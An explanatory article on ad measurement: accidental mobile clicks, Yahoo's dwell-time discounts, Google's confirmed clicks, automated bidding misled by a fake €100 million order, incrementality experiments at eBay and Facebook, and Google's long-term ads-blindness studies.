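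The formula is meant to give advertisers equal value for money on every app, but applying it only to accidental clicks doesn't achieve this. At $1 a click, 100 clicks on the best app cost $100 and bring 95 deliberate visits, or $1.05 each. On the second app, 76 deliberate clicks at full price and 24 accidental ones at 80 cents cost $95.20, or $1.25 per deliberate visit. To bring that down to $1.05, Yahoo would have to charge 80 cents for all 100 clicks.

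Tolomei and colleagues call the short-term loss of revenue marginal but keep the figure confidential. They report that the loss was 73.1% smaller than if Yahoo had charged nothing for accidental clicks, so advertisers still paid about $73 for every $100 that these clicks would have brought in.

Facebook found that when people clicked an ad it had placed in another company's app or site, then spent less than two seconds on the advertiser's page, the click was almost always accidental. It went further than Yahoo and Google with a simpler rule, announcing in *Updates to Clicks and Impression Reporting* (2017) that it would no longer count such clicks in advertisers' campaigns.

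Another weakness of discounts is that the company that calculates them also loses money on them. Google's Smart Pricing programme lowered the price of clicks according to a "conversion score" for the site that showed the ad. Advertisers sued in 2011, accusing Google of manipulating the formula to shrink the discounts (Reuters, 2025) and of unfairly leaving out clicks on mobile devices between 2004 and 2011 (Courthouse News). Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle these claims and another about ads shown outside the areas that advertisers had chosen.

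### Cleaning the training data

Yahoo also used the thresholds to drop accidental clicks from the click model's training data. In an A/B test on about 1.8% of ad traffic in the apps concerned, the retrained model raised click-through rate by 3.9% and revenue per thousand ads shown by 0.2%. The ads it chose were therefore clicked more often but earned about 3.6% less per click (1.002 ÷ 1.039). Tolomei and colleagues took the extra clicks as a sign of more relevant ads, but they did not report dwell time or conversions for the test. Their evidence that the model had improved was the rise in click-through rate, which accidental clicks also inflate.

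Kaplan and Shtoff, who worked on the same ad system after Yahoo became part of Verizon Media, report that the company never adopted the filtered model because it predicted too few clicks and won fewer auctions in live tests. The earlier, more favorable account can also be true, since revenue per thousand ads can rise while the number of ads falls. Later attempts to correct for the missing clicks also did badly.

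Advertisers pay for accidental clicks, so a model that ignores them underestimates what an ad will earn. Suppose an ad gets 10,000 views, with 100 deliberate clicks and 4 accidental ones. If engineers delete the accidental clicks, the model predicts a click rate of 1.00% when the real rate is 1.04%. Its low bids then lose to those of rival systems competing for the same space, and fall below the minimum price that some publishers set.

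Kaplan and Shtoff instead spread the weight of the accidental clicks over all the views without a deliberate click. A small separate model estimates the chance of an accidental click from the device, the position and how many ads the user saw in the past month. People new to Yahoo's sites clicked by accident most often. The main model then trains on a label of 1 for each deliberate click and the estimated chance of an accidental click for every other view, including the views that had one. In the example, the other 9,900 views get labels averaging 0.0004. All the labels still add up to 104, but no particular ad gets credit for an accidental click.

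This version raised revenue by 1.18% in an 11-day test, even though the company had dwell times for only 13% of clicks. The test ran the new model on 1% of traffic and the old model on another 1%. With a three-second threshold, 4.17% of all clicks counted as accidental, or about a third of the clicks with dwell times.

The new training method improved the match between people and ads, but Kaplan and Shtoff say they did not aim to reduce accidental clicks. A badly placed ad slot kept its value because the model now predicted accidental clicks there more accurately and still included them in the expected revenue.

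### Google's second tap

Google tried to prevent accidental taps from counting as clicks. In December 2012 it introduced "confirmed clicks" for image banners in smartphone apps, extending an earlier version for text ads. If users tapped near a banner's edge, they saw a prompt to confirm the click. Weiss (2012), in *Google Working to End Errant Clicks on Mobile Ads*, quotes the company's early finding that conversion rates improved notably while click-through rate fell slightly.

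By June 2015 Google was blocking taps near the edge of mobile image ads. On full-screen ads for apps, it blocked taps on the app's icon, which was near the close button. It also made ads unclickable for a moment after they appeared. Google reported that conversion rates on display ads rose by an average of 15%.

A conversion rate is conversions divided by clicks, so it rises when useless clicks disappear, even if nobody buys anything more. If 1,000 clicks bring 20 sales, the rate is 2%. Without 130 accidental clicks, the same 20 sales give a rate of 2.3%, a 15% rise. The advertiser saves the price of 130 clicks, and the publisher and Google lose that revenue. Google gave no totals for clicks, conversions or publishers' income, so readers can't tell from the figure whether sales changed. It also cited outside studies estimating that up to half of mobile clicks were accidental. If the changes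 had removed that many, the conversion rate would have doubled.

The following year Google applied the same protections to native ads, which imitate the content around them. Jacobson (2016), in *Preventing accidental clicks for a better mobile ads experience*, reported that conversion rates rose by over 10% with "minimal impact to long term publisher revenue", but gave no short-term figure. The long-term claim is presumably based on advertisers bidding more once each click is worth more. However, higher bids benefit every publisher that shows the ads, while the publishers with the worst layouts lose the income from the accidental clicks.

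Google's *About Confirmed Click* describes the current rule. Software requires a second tap wherever it detects accidental clicks, and removes the requirement after a sustained improvement. There is no manual review or appeal. The rule covers only ads bought through Google Ads, so ads bought elsewhere still open on the first tap, even in the same position.

Google's "confirmed clicks" restriction can severely reduce affected publishers' revenue in the short term. Sources in Digiday's *New Google ‘confirmed clicks’ plan could depress publisher revenue*, written during the Covid lockdowns, said revenue from automated ad sales fell by 40% to 60%. One publisher's revenue fell from $10,000 a day to $3,000, and it waited three weeks for the restriction to end. The sources were firms that help publishers earn money from ads, and they heard mostly from publishers in trouble.

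One of them told Digiday that click-through rates fell from between 0.8% and 1% to 0.1%. He thought the prompt frightened people who feared a scam. If the second tap had stopped only accidental clicks, about nine in ten clicks would have been accidental. Google says people who meant to click typically still do, but it publishes no figure for how many give up.

### Dwell time as a target

Yahoo had already added dwell time to its ad ranking. Barbieri, Silvestri and Lalmas (2016), in *Improving Post-Click User Engagement on Native Ads via Survival Analysis*, scored ads by combining the probability of a click with the probability that the visit would last beyond a set time. They predicted the second probability from the ad's history and from features of the advertiser's page, such as the amount of text and the number of images, menus and checkboxes. In a live test, click-through rate rose, visits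 grew longer and fewer people left immediately. The new score selected for longer visits and fewer immediate exits, so those two results can't show that people found the pages more useful.

Advertisers who know how their ads are scored can try to raise the score. *Generating actionable suggestions for improving user engagement with online advertisements*, a patent by Trevisiol, Tolomei and colleagues assigned to Yahoo's parent company, describes a system that rates an ad partly on its predicted dwell time and suggests ways to increase it. An advertiser might respond by making the page clearer and more useful, but a longer form or a hidden price could also keep people there. Slow loading could increase dwell time too, since Yahoo measured it from the tap. Publishers could also exploit the billing threshold. If most accidental visits last about two seconds, an app that took one second longer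 to reappear would turn many of them into full-price clicks.

A page can lengthen visits by stopping people from leaving. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) reports a rise in pages that interfere with the browser's back button, sometimes through code from an advertising platform. Since 15 June 2026, such pages have risked demotion or removal from search results. Google doesn't say these pages do this to increase dwell time, but any system that measures interest by how long visitors take to return would count trapped visitors as interested.

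*How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (Bjorke, 2025) describes an alternative, in which Google uses language models to inspect the ad's surroundings. The models move through apps and websites as a person would, take screenshots and look for hidden ads or missing buttons, and people review what they flag, according to PPC Land. Invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad placement fell by 40% between December 2023 and October 2024, by Google's internal count. Bjorke told the trade press that the work remains "tit for tat", because publishers who cheat change their methods when detection improves.

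Meta still uses dwell time, but in a smaller role. *Improving Ads Ranking Models with Auxiliary Supervision* (Bhale, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose main task is to predict whether a click will lead to a conversion. About half of its training examples have no conversion label, so it also learns to predict other signals, including dwell time, which is sorted into bands such as under 10 seconds, 10 seconds to a minute, and over a minute. Meta does not use these extra predictions when it ranks ads. It skips the dwell-time task for clicks that don't open in a browser, because treating their missing dwell times as short visits can make the model worse.

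Bhale and colleagues warn that a long visit does not necessarily indicate a conversion. They searched for combinations of signals that would make a better label. Of the clicks that the most helpful combination marked, 91% had led to a conversion. An advertiser who only keeps people on a page longer gains less from a model that learns from conversions than from one that ranks by dwell time, provided that the conversions are real.

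## Automated bidding: sales that were fake or would have happened anyway

Many advertisers now let software bid for them in every auction instead of choosing a bid for each click. They report each sale and its value to the platform, and the software bids to maximize the reported value per euro spent. It therefore learns only from sales that advertisers report and the platform credits to its ads.

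The reports come from tracking code. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes Facebook's version, the *conversion pixel*, which an advertiser might put on its order confirmation page. When the page loads, the code sends Facebook a record of the event. Facebook relies on the advertiser to classify the event, and a loaded page doesn't prove that anyone has paid.

Google's version of this bidding aims at a target *return on ad spend* (ROAS), which is the reported value of conversions divided by the cost of the ads. In the example in Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*, a shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for each $1 of ads sets a target of 500%. In simplified form:

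bid per click = predicted conversion value per click ÷ target ROAS

Suppose 2% of clicks lead to an order and the average order is €100. A click is then worth €2 in sales, and a target of 500% gives a bid of 40 cents. Halving the target to 250% doubles the bid. According to *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period* (Rijo, 2026), a Google product manager confirmed in October 2026 that bids on steady campaigns scale in proportion to a new target.

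### An order for €100 million

In September 2025 someone placed an order worth €100,155,937.50 at an online shop and chose to pay by invoice. The shop's tracking code reported the sale to Google before any payment was due, and the buyer never paid. The cost of the shop's Google ad campaigns rose to €32,111.93, €15,482.94 more than usual. Ruben Runneboom, whose agency TaskForce Performance Marketing ran the campaigns, described the incident on LinkedIn, and PPC Land reported it.

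The campaigns' total reported value was €100,258,485.42, or €102,547.92 without the fake order. Dividing these totals by the cost gives a reported ROAS of about 312,000% and a real one of 319%. PPC Land puts the reported ROAS at 109,989%, which is also implausibly high for a shop. That figure would fit a cost nearly three times as high, so it may cover other dates or campaigns.

If the €100 million is spread over 10,000 clicks that really bring in €2 each, the average click appears to be worth about €10,000. With a target of 500%, the bid under the simplified formula rises from 40 cents to about €2,000.

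Google's bidder can't have worked that crudely, because the cost less than doubled. An auction winner also pays only enough to beat the next bidder, however high its own bid. For most campaigns, Google charges at most twice the average daily budget on any one day, according to *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*. The shop's costs reached 1.93 times their usual level, which is close to that limit if the campaign normally spent its whole budget. PPC Land instead credits the agency with limiting the cost, as it noticed the unusual spending within hours.

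The shop probably lost less than the extra €15,483, since the money paid for real clicks and some of those visitors may have bought something. Nobody has said who placed the fake order or why. Another advertiser replied to Runneboom's post that the same thing had happened to him with a fake purchase of €10 million.

### Checking sales before the bidder learns from them

Afterwards the agency set up an e-mail alarm for days when the reported value exceeds €20,000 from fewer than 30 conversions, which means an average order of more than €667. The alarm would have caught the fake order on its first day, but the bidding would have continued at least until someone read the e-mail.

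A value cap works without anyone having to act. If the shop had limited every reported order to €1,000, the fake order would have added about 1% to the real sales. Runneboom objected that a cap could hide the attempt from the people who need to know about it. A shop can avoid this by sending the capped value to the bidder and the original value to the alarm. The cap still has to be high enough not to undervalue genuine large orders.

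The agency also began reporting invoice orders only after the customer pays. This fixes the original flaw but slows the signal. If customers have 30 days to pay, the bidder receives the data on a good click a month late.

An advertiser can make Google's bidder ignore bad data already in the system by applying a *data exclusion*, which was the agency's first step. The tool removes clicks, as Google's *About data exclusions* explains, so it also discards the genuine sales that followed those clicks. If reports were wrong from 15 to 18 October and customers usually take five days to buy, the advertiser should exclude clicks from 10 to 18 October. Performance should start to settle after a few days, but if the problem affected a week or more of clicks, the disruption may last one or two times the usual delay between click and purchase. The exclusion does not remove the false sales from the advertiser's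 reports.

Budget limits reduce the damage but don't prevent it. According to Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget*, a campaign with an average daily budget of €1,000 can spend €2,000 in a single day. Advertisers can't opt out or use the average budget as a hard daily cap. Some Search and Shopping advertisers can set a maximum bid, but Google advises against it because it restricts the bidder.

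None of these alarms is likely to catch a modest error. *Saving ROAS with Data Exclusions*, by Nils Rooijmans, who manages Google Ads for clients, describes a client whose tracking went wrong for three days. About 40% of conversions were reported at roughly 135% of their true value. If those orders were otherwise typical, total reported value was 14% too high, and a reported ROAS of 500% was really 439%.

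Correctly reported orders can also mislead the bidder. Fashion customers often order a dress in three sizes and send two back. If the shop reports the full order and never subtracts the returns, the bidder will favour people who order a lot and keep little. Rooijmans, in *is it time to negotiate your raise in 2025*, calls this problem the biggest obstacle to growth for fashion retailers.

### Credit for sales that were already coming

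Anyone who looked could see the fake order, but it is harder to notice when a campaign is credited with real sales it did not cause.

*Last-click* credit assigns the whole sale to the last ad the buyer clicked before buying. Other rules also credit ads that the buyer saw without clicking, or divide the sale between several ads. All of these rules start with a sale and assign it to earlier ads. *Explaining incrementality* (Rijo, 2026) defines the *incrementality* of advertising as the share of outcomes it caused. Measuring it requires knowing what would have happened without the campaign, which nobody can observe directly.

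An imaginary shop spends €2,000 on ads for each of two groups of 10,000 people. People in the first group have recently put something in a basket on the shop's site, and people in the second have never heard of the shop. Every order is worth €50, and every buyer in a group that gets ads clicks on one before buying.

| | People with full baskets | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers without ads | 500 | 20 |
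| Buyers with ads | 510 | 120 |
| Sales credited to the ads | €25,500 | €6,000 |
| Credited ROAS | 1,275% | 300% |
| Sales caused by the ads | €500 | €5,000 |
| Gain or loss on €2,000 of ads, before the cost of goods | −75% | +150% |

With a target return of 500%, the bidder will raise its bids for people with full baskets and cut them for strangers. The shop's reported return will improve as the bidder moves money from ads that work to ads that lose three quarters of their cost. The sales are real and paid for, so a value cap or an outlier alarm won't help.

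Google's bidder takes into account whether someone is on the advertiser's *remarketing* lists, which typically contain people who have visited its site. These people are more likely to buy, with or without an ad. In *you can’t scale a lie*, Rooijmans recounts a case from another specialist, Sarah Stemen. Her client was celebrating record Black Friday sales and a high ROAS from Performance Max, a type of Google campaign in which software decides where the ads appear. Stemen found that the campaign was getting credit for sales to people who were already searching for the company by name, although she had asked Google to exclude such searches.

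### eBay switches off its search ads

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports the best-known test of this problem, which measured what happened when eBay stopped buying search ads in 2012.

eBay first tested its ads on *brand keywords*, searches that include the name "eBay". It stopped these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine and kept them on Google for comparison. Clicks on the free link to eBay on the same page replaced about 99.5% of the lost ad clicks. The ads had no measurable short-term benefit because eBay had been paying for visitors who would have come anyway.

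For other keywords, such as product names, the free link might be far down the page or missing. The researchers therefore switched off eBay's non-brand Google ads in about 30% of US media markets for roughly two months and compared sales there with sales in the remaining markets. Sales were only about 0.7% lower without the ads.

| How eBay's return on non-brand ads was estimated | Return after subtracting the cost of the ads |
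|---|---|
| Comparing spending and sales across markets and days | +4,173% |
| The same comparison, adjusted for market and date | +1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% |

A return of −63% means that each dollar of ads brought eBay 37 cents of revenue. The estimate from the adjusted comparison was over $17. The experiment was imprecise, with a 95% interval from −124% to −3%, but even the top of that range is a loss. The usual method failed because eBay paid by the click. When more people wanted to buy things, more of them searched, clicked and bought, so spending and sales rose together whether or not the ads had any effect.

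The ads led new and infrequent customers to buy more, but most of the cost went to clicks by frequent customers, whose purchases hardly changed. The average return of −63% therefore doesn't mean that eBay should never advertise.

eBay's result may not apply to smaller companies, because almost everyone in America had heard of eBay. A small shop has few regular customers to waste ad money on, and its rivals may buy ads on its name. *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* (Coviello, Gneezy and Goette, 2017) repeated the brand-keyword test at Edmunds.com, a less famous car-shopping site, and more than half of the paid traffic disappeared. *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (Simonov, Nosko and Rao, 2018) reports experiments on Bing covering thousands of brands. Where no rival was advertising, a brand's ad on its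 own name added only a few per cent to its traffic, and the effect was smaller for larger brands. Rivals that did advertise could take a much larger share of the clicks if the brand left them the top position.

The objection is therefore right about how far eBay's result generalises, but the usual method of measurement is still unreliable because it would have shown a high return in either case.

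### Hundreds of experiments at Facebook

Facebook has much more data about people than eBay had about its markets, so careful statistics might be able to replace experiments at Facebook. Gordon and his co-authors, one of whom worked at Meta, tested this on 663 advertising experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered 7.4 million people, 10% of them in a control group that never saw the ad.

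They then ignored the control groups and tried to get the same results by comparing people who saw each ad with people who could have seen it but didn't. They had over 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of whether that person would respond to the ad. One method, matching, compared people with a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, modeled both who saw the ad and who bought, and used those models to adjust for differences between the groups.

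*Lift* is the increase in conversions relative to what would have happened without the ad. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

At a lift of 5%, people who saw the ad made 105 purchases for every 100 they would have made without it. The better of the two statistical methods gives an estimate of 24 extra purchases instead of 5.

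Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. People who use Facebook a lot see more ads and also shop online more, and the auction then favours people Facebook expects to buy. To correct for this selection, analysts would need a record of every auction, including the ads that lost, and platforms generally don't keep one. The methods did better on campaigns aimed at new customers than on remarketing, where more people would have bought without the ad.

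These results are also relevant to the objection about eBay, because they cover many advertisers and the typical ad did have an effect. But the advertisers had all chosen to run experiments, and the sample included only campaigns with at least a million people in the test group, so the results provide little evidence about small shops. A positive lift also doesn't mean that an ad earned back its cost.

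Advertisers can easily confuse a model's estimate with an experiment's result, since both can be called lift. In *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x*, Rijo (2026) uses the gap between 83% and 29% to ask which lift figures should count as proof.

### The price of a lift test

A *lift test* randomly withholds a campaign's ads from part of its audience, the control group. In Facebook's version, the ad still enters auctions for people in the control group. If it wins, Facebook shows them the runner-up, which is what they would have seen if the campaign didn't exist. Facebook covers the difference in price between the two ads.

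Analysts compare everyone in the test group with everyone in the control group, including people in the test group who never saw the ad. Leaving those people out would bring back the selection that randomisation is meant to remove. The effect on people who did see the ad is then:

(conversion rate in test group − conversion rate in control group) ÷ share of test group who saw the ad

If 1.04% of the test group and 1.00% of the control group made a purchase, and 80% of the test group saw the ad, the ad raised the chance of a purchase by 0.05 percentage points among those who saw it.

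Suppose a campaign can reach a million people, 1% of whom would buy without the ads. If running the ads raises that to 1.05%, a difference that small is hard to measure.

| | 10% in control group | 50% in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by withholding ads | 50 | 250 |
| Typical 95% range for the estimated lift | −1.5% to +11.5% | +1% to +9% |

The smaller control group costs less, but its results can't rule out that the ads did nothing. The larger group's results can, but the lift could still be as low as 1% or as high as 9%, and the advertiser loses five times as many sales. Losing those sales costs the advertiser money overall only if the ads were worth buying, and in a campaign like eBay's, withholding the ads saves money.

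Google's Conversion Lift studies allow control groups of 1% to 50%, and Google recommends running them for at least 14 days (*Set up Conversion Lift based on users*). In studies of products that people take longer to buy, Google found that stopping earlier reduced the measured lift by as much as 17%. Most advertisers run only one or two studies a year, so a bidder that adjusts its bids at every auction is corrected with causal evidence only every six months or so, if at all.

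### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

The more ambitious remedy is to change what the bidder maximises. An ordinary bidder values showing someone an ad at

order value × p(buys if shown the ad)

while a causal bidder values it at

order value × [p(buys if shown the ad) − p(buys if not shown the ad)]

In the example of the two groups, a person with a full basket is worth €2.55 under the ordinary formula and a stranger is worth 60 cents. The values fall to 5 cents and 50 cents under the causal formula, so the stranger is worth more. Since the ads cost 20 cents a person, the shop should advertise only to the strangers.

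The second probability is the difficult one because the same person can't both see and not see the ad, so no training example contains the difference. The bidder has to estimate it by comparing randomised groups, and the result is small and less certain than either of the two numbers being subtracted. If the estimate is too high for some group of users, the bidder will spend more on them, much as an auction favours the ad with the largest overestimate.

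Meta announced a product called Incremental Attribution on 4 June 2025, according to PPC Land. Advertisers can use it to bid for incremental conversions even if they have never run a lift test, Meta told Marketing-Interactive. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reported that advertisers who tried the setting saw an average improvement of 20%. An advertiser without its own lift test has to trust Meta's estimate both for choosing the audience and for judging the result.

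Google's approach is more indirect. It says it calibrates its "data-driven" rule for dividing credit on signals of incrementality, but Target ROAS still maximises the conversion value that advertisers report. Google also says that campaigns with automated bidding for conversions show higher lift than campaigns with manual bids. This is some evidence that automated bidders don't mainly find people who would have bought anyway, but advertisers choose their own bidding method, and those who choose automation may differ in other ways. The comparisons that failed at Facebook had the same weakness.

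### Cheaper tests and reasons to avoid them

Google has made experiments much cheaper. By November 2025, a test that might once have cost more than $100,000 could be run for $5,000, according to Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025). Part of the saving comes from a Bayesian method that adds data from past campaigns to each study, as Google's *About Bayesian methodology in Conversion Lift* explains.

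Past data can dominate a small study. Suppose earlier campaigns suggest a lift of 10%, give or take 5 points, and a new test finds no lift, give or take 10 points. Weighting each result by its precision gives a combined estimate of 8%. Even with past data, studies that Google rates as having "Low" feasibility have at most a 30% chance of a conclusive result, compared with 60% to 90% for those rated "High", according to PPC Land.

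Advertisers can set up these user-level tests themselves for video and some other campaigns. For Search, Shopping and Performance Max, they have to ask a Google representative, even though eBay lost its money on search ads and Stemen found the misplaced credit in Performance Max. Advertisers can also run regional tests like eBay's. Google's tool for these left beta in September 2026, and Google claims it lowers the cost of the tests by 31%. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Meridian GeoX exits beta claiming 31% cheaper geo experiments* that nobody has yet shown this saving outside Google's own tests.

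In a survey of 121 senior American marketers, 93% still used the platforms' own figures, according to *Only 9% of brands say they excel at unified measurement, Winterberry finds* (Rijo, 2026). Lifesight, which sells measurement services, paid for the survey.

Platforms have mixed incentives to test whether ads cause sales. They earn money from the ads either way, and a test like eBay's can lead a large advertiser to stop buying them. But a platform whose ads work benefits from tests that show it, especially if the usual rule, which credits a sale to the last ad clicked, favors a competitor. Meta argued in a May 2025 white paper, based on 307 studies by 54 advertisers, that this last-click rule misstates where sales come from (PPC Land, 2025). People often see an ad on Instagram and later click one on Google, so Meta stands to gain if advertisers agree.

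The conflict extends to the bidding targets. Some advertisers with limited budgets had set a target return on ad spend of 200% and were getting 400%. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, a change Google made on 17 August 2026 pulls such campaigns back towards the target. At the same budget, a fall from 400% to 200% halves the reported sales. Google says the aim is more consistent and predictable performance. Advertisers who notice the change can raise their targets.

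A marketing manager whose budget depends on a high ROAS has little reason to commission a test that might show the ads didn't cause most of the sales it counts. Gordon and colleagues mention internal pressure to skip the control group so that a campaign reaches as many people as possible. Platform staff may have similar incentives. Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, alleges in a tribunal claim that Meta overstated the ROAS of its Shops ads by nearly a fifth. Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’* reports that this ROAS was part of his team's internal performance target, which he says the team would have missed without the overstatement.

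## Google: the delayed cost of showing more ads

Platforms can misjudge what an ad earns as badly as advertisers do. Showing more ads on a page brings in more money the same day, but when people keep seeing poor ads, their underlying tendency to click on ads gradually falls. Researchers at Google call this *ads blindness*, and they call the rise in that tendency when ads improve *ads sightedness*. Both changes take weeks or months. A two-week A/B test of a higher *ad load* (the number or share of ads on a page, in a session or in an hour) therefore captures the extra revenue but almost none of the blindness.

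Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google's Search Ads group measured the delayed effect of showing more ads and what the company changed as a result. The post summarises their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015).

### How a gain becomes a loss

The paper splits search revenue into six factors, much as Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's query count into three. Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, a long review of experiments on the harm that ads do to websites, quotes the equation:

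revenue = users × (tasks ÷ user) × (queries ÷ task) × (ads ÷ query) × (clicks ÷ ad) × (cost ÷ click)

Raising the ad load immediately increases the number of ads per query. It usually also lowers clicks per ad slightly, because the extra ads are weaker than those already on the page. Clicks per ad then fall further as users learn to ignore ads. The number of users and the number of tasks each brings to Google could also fall if the ads annoy people, but Google's experiments detected no statistically significant learned effect on either. According to a footnote that Gwern quotes, Google's attention to quality may explain this, and experiments on other sites did show effects on overall use.

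In an example with invented figures, a search engine handles a million queries a week, shows two ads per query and earns 50 cents a click. It then raises the number of ads to 2.4 per query. Continued exposure to the extra ads eventually cuts the click rate by a further 20%, and about 63% of that decline happens in the first ten weeks.

| Illustrative figures | Normal ad load | Higher ad load | Difference |
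|---|---|---|---|
| Ads per query | 2.0 | 2.4 | +20% |
| Clicks per ad, week 1 | 5.0% | 4.6% | −8% |
| Revenue, week 1 | $50,000 | $55,200 | +10.4% |
| Revenue, week 8 | $50,000 | $49,600 | −0.7% |
| Revenue, week 26 | $50,000 | $45,100 | −9.9% |
| Revenue, whole year | $2,600,000 | $2,412,000 | −7.2% |

A two-week test would show a 9.3% gain in revenue. Weekly revenue drops below its old level in week 8, but total revenue for the first quarter is still up 1.3%, and cumulative revenue stays above what the old ad load would have earned until week 16. By then the company has probably extended the higher load to all users. With no group left on the old load for comparison, the decline looks like a weak market, and a manager under pressure might respond by adding more ads.

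### Separating learning from everything else

Running the A/B test for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. The difference between the two groups at the end of a long test includes both what people have learned and the direct effect of showing them different ads, and the direct effect changes over time. In the example, the weaker ads cut the click rate by 8% on the first day. If shops buy better ads in December, that gap might shrink to 5% even if nobody has learned anything. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to correct for such shifts with statistical models and found it practically impossible, because the learned effect is often much smaller than the direct one.

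They changed the experiment instead. In the first design, the two groups see different ads for several months, and then both see the same ads. This last stage, which Google calls a *post-period*, is an A/A test, the kind that Microsoft used to look for faults in its experiment system. If the groups were alike to begin with, any difference in their behaviour during the post-period must come from what they experienced earlier. Google checks that they were alike with a similar comparison before the test.

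Suppose the search engine ends its test after twelve weeks and shows everyone two ads per query. People who had the normal ad load click on 5.0% of ads, while those who had the higher load click on 4.3% of the same ads, so they have learned to click 14% less.

With a post-period, the researchers get no result until the treatment is over. The second design gives them a running measurement. One group gets the higher load every day. A second group also gets it, but Google draws that group afresh each day from a large pool of people who otherwise see the normal load. On any given day the two groups see the same kind of page, and they differ only in how much of it they have seen before. The learned effect is then

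(click rate of the long-exposed group ÷ click rate of the fresh group) − 1

In the twelfth week of the example, the fresh group would still click on about 4.6% of ads and the long-exposed group on about 4.0%. Seasonal changes affect both groups, so they largely cancel out in the comparison.

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted this measure for ten changes to ad load and ranking. In each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new level and then flattened out. Exponential curves fitted reasonably well, and one learning rate served for all ten:

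learned effect after t weeks = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the shared learning rate. Once researchers know k, they can estimate the final effect from an early result. In the example, k is 0.1 per week, so a third of the decline appears after four weeks. Researchers would multiply the four-week result by three, which would also triple its random error.

Both designs depend on recognising the same person for months. Google's unit was usually the cookie, a small file that identifies a browser. Someone who deletes their cookies or searches on another device looks like a new user with no recorded history. The resulting mix of histories tends to make the learned effect look smaller than it is. People whose cookies survive for months may also be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues answer that ad quality predicted the effects they measured, and there is no obvious reason why ad quality should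 predict errors caused by the cookies.

Google still uses fixed groups. Its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a test in which users stayed in the same group until at least day 78, so that Google could measure how their behavior changed as they learned. Google repeated the analysis using only cookies and accounts that were older than the experiment, in case newer ones had hidden a larger effect.

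Neither design measures how advertisers would change their bids if Google showed fewer ads to all users, because every advertiser bids in both groups of users. An estimate of long-term revenue therefore needs an assumption about ad prices as well as a measurement of clicks.

### Predicting the long run from a short test

Google can't wait three months to judge every change to its ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* therefore includes a model that predicts the learned effect from metrics available in a short test. The main predictors are the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they lead to. In outline, the calculation is

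long-term revenue ≈ short-term revenue × (1 + predicted learned effect)

In the example, revenue rises to 110.4% of its old level, but a predicted learned effect of −20% brings it down to about 88%. The company could reject the higher ad load after two weeks, even though the test showed a gain. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* also recommends, more generally, basing launch decisions on short-term metrics that predict long-term value.

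The model was fitted to very little data. Each data point was a whole study, usually with about three months of exposure, and Hohnhold and colleagues remark on how odd it is to work with "extremely small data" at Google. With so few studies and many possible predictors, some predictors will fit by luck. The usual check is to fit the model to some of the studies and see whether it predicts the others. This check overstates the model's accuracy if the studies used for fitting and testing are too alike, and several of Google's studies tested similar changes. To avoid this, the researchers kept related studies on the same side of the split. They also chose simple models that a person could interpret.

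The effects of changes to the page's design, such as the look of an ad, were much harder to predict, and the published model leaves them out. A click model trained on today's layout could miss the long-term effect of making ads look more like ordinary results.

An internal presentation by Google (2023), made public as an exhibit in *United States v. Google*, adds another limit. It says that Google can predict blindness for small variations in the short-term metrics. It also describes an active search through possible auctions using offline simulation. Such a search will tend to favour auctions whose long-term value the model overestimates. Google guards against this by running long-term blindness experiments to confirm that revenue per thousand queries is in fact higher.

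### A cost for each ad

In 2011 Google changed the ranking of its search ads to take account of the long-term effect of showing each one. The new ranking gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after they clicked. Google's presentation contains the core of a later version of the score, which the company calls long-term value:

LTV = bid × predicted click-through rate − β

The first part is the expected revenue from one view, as in the basic ad auction. The second part, β, is labeled the "blindness" cost, a charge for the future clicks that the ad is likely to lose. According to testimony in a transcript published by The Capitol Forum (2023), LTV is Google's internal name for Ad Rank.

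Suppose a debt-relief firm bids $4 a click and 1% of viewers will click its ad, while a florist bids $1 and 3% will click. The debt-relief ad is worth $40 per thousand views and the florist's $30. If people usually regret clicking on the debt-relief ad, Google might set its blindness cost at $25 per thousand views and the florist's at $5. Subtracting these costs gives scores of $15 and $25, so the florist wins.

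The same mechanism affects prices. Google explains in its presentation that raising β increases what advertisers pay and makes an ad more likely to appear lower down or not at all. It also says that it sets these reserves mainly to limit blindness and that the effects on pricing follow from that. An outsider can't easily tell how much of a later recovery in revenue came from users clicking more and how much from advertisers paying more.

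PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* describes a later proposal by researchers. In their model, each ad a person sees raises or lowers their future click rate, and the auction chooses ads for their total value over time. A bad ad therefore does the most harm when it reaches someone who would otherwise have kept clicking for years.

### Half as many ads on phones

Google's experiments found strong long-term effects on smartphones. Over two years the company cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% in a sequence of launches. One launch reached another tenth of traffic each week for ten weeks, with a holdback group that kept the old load. By the end, all ten cohorts had the same reduced load, but the first had been on it for nine weeks longer than the last. Clicks per ad jumped as soon as a cohort got the new load, because its ads were better on average, and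 then kept climbing. The cohorts that had switched earliest clicked the most, which is evidence of learning.

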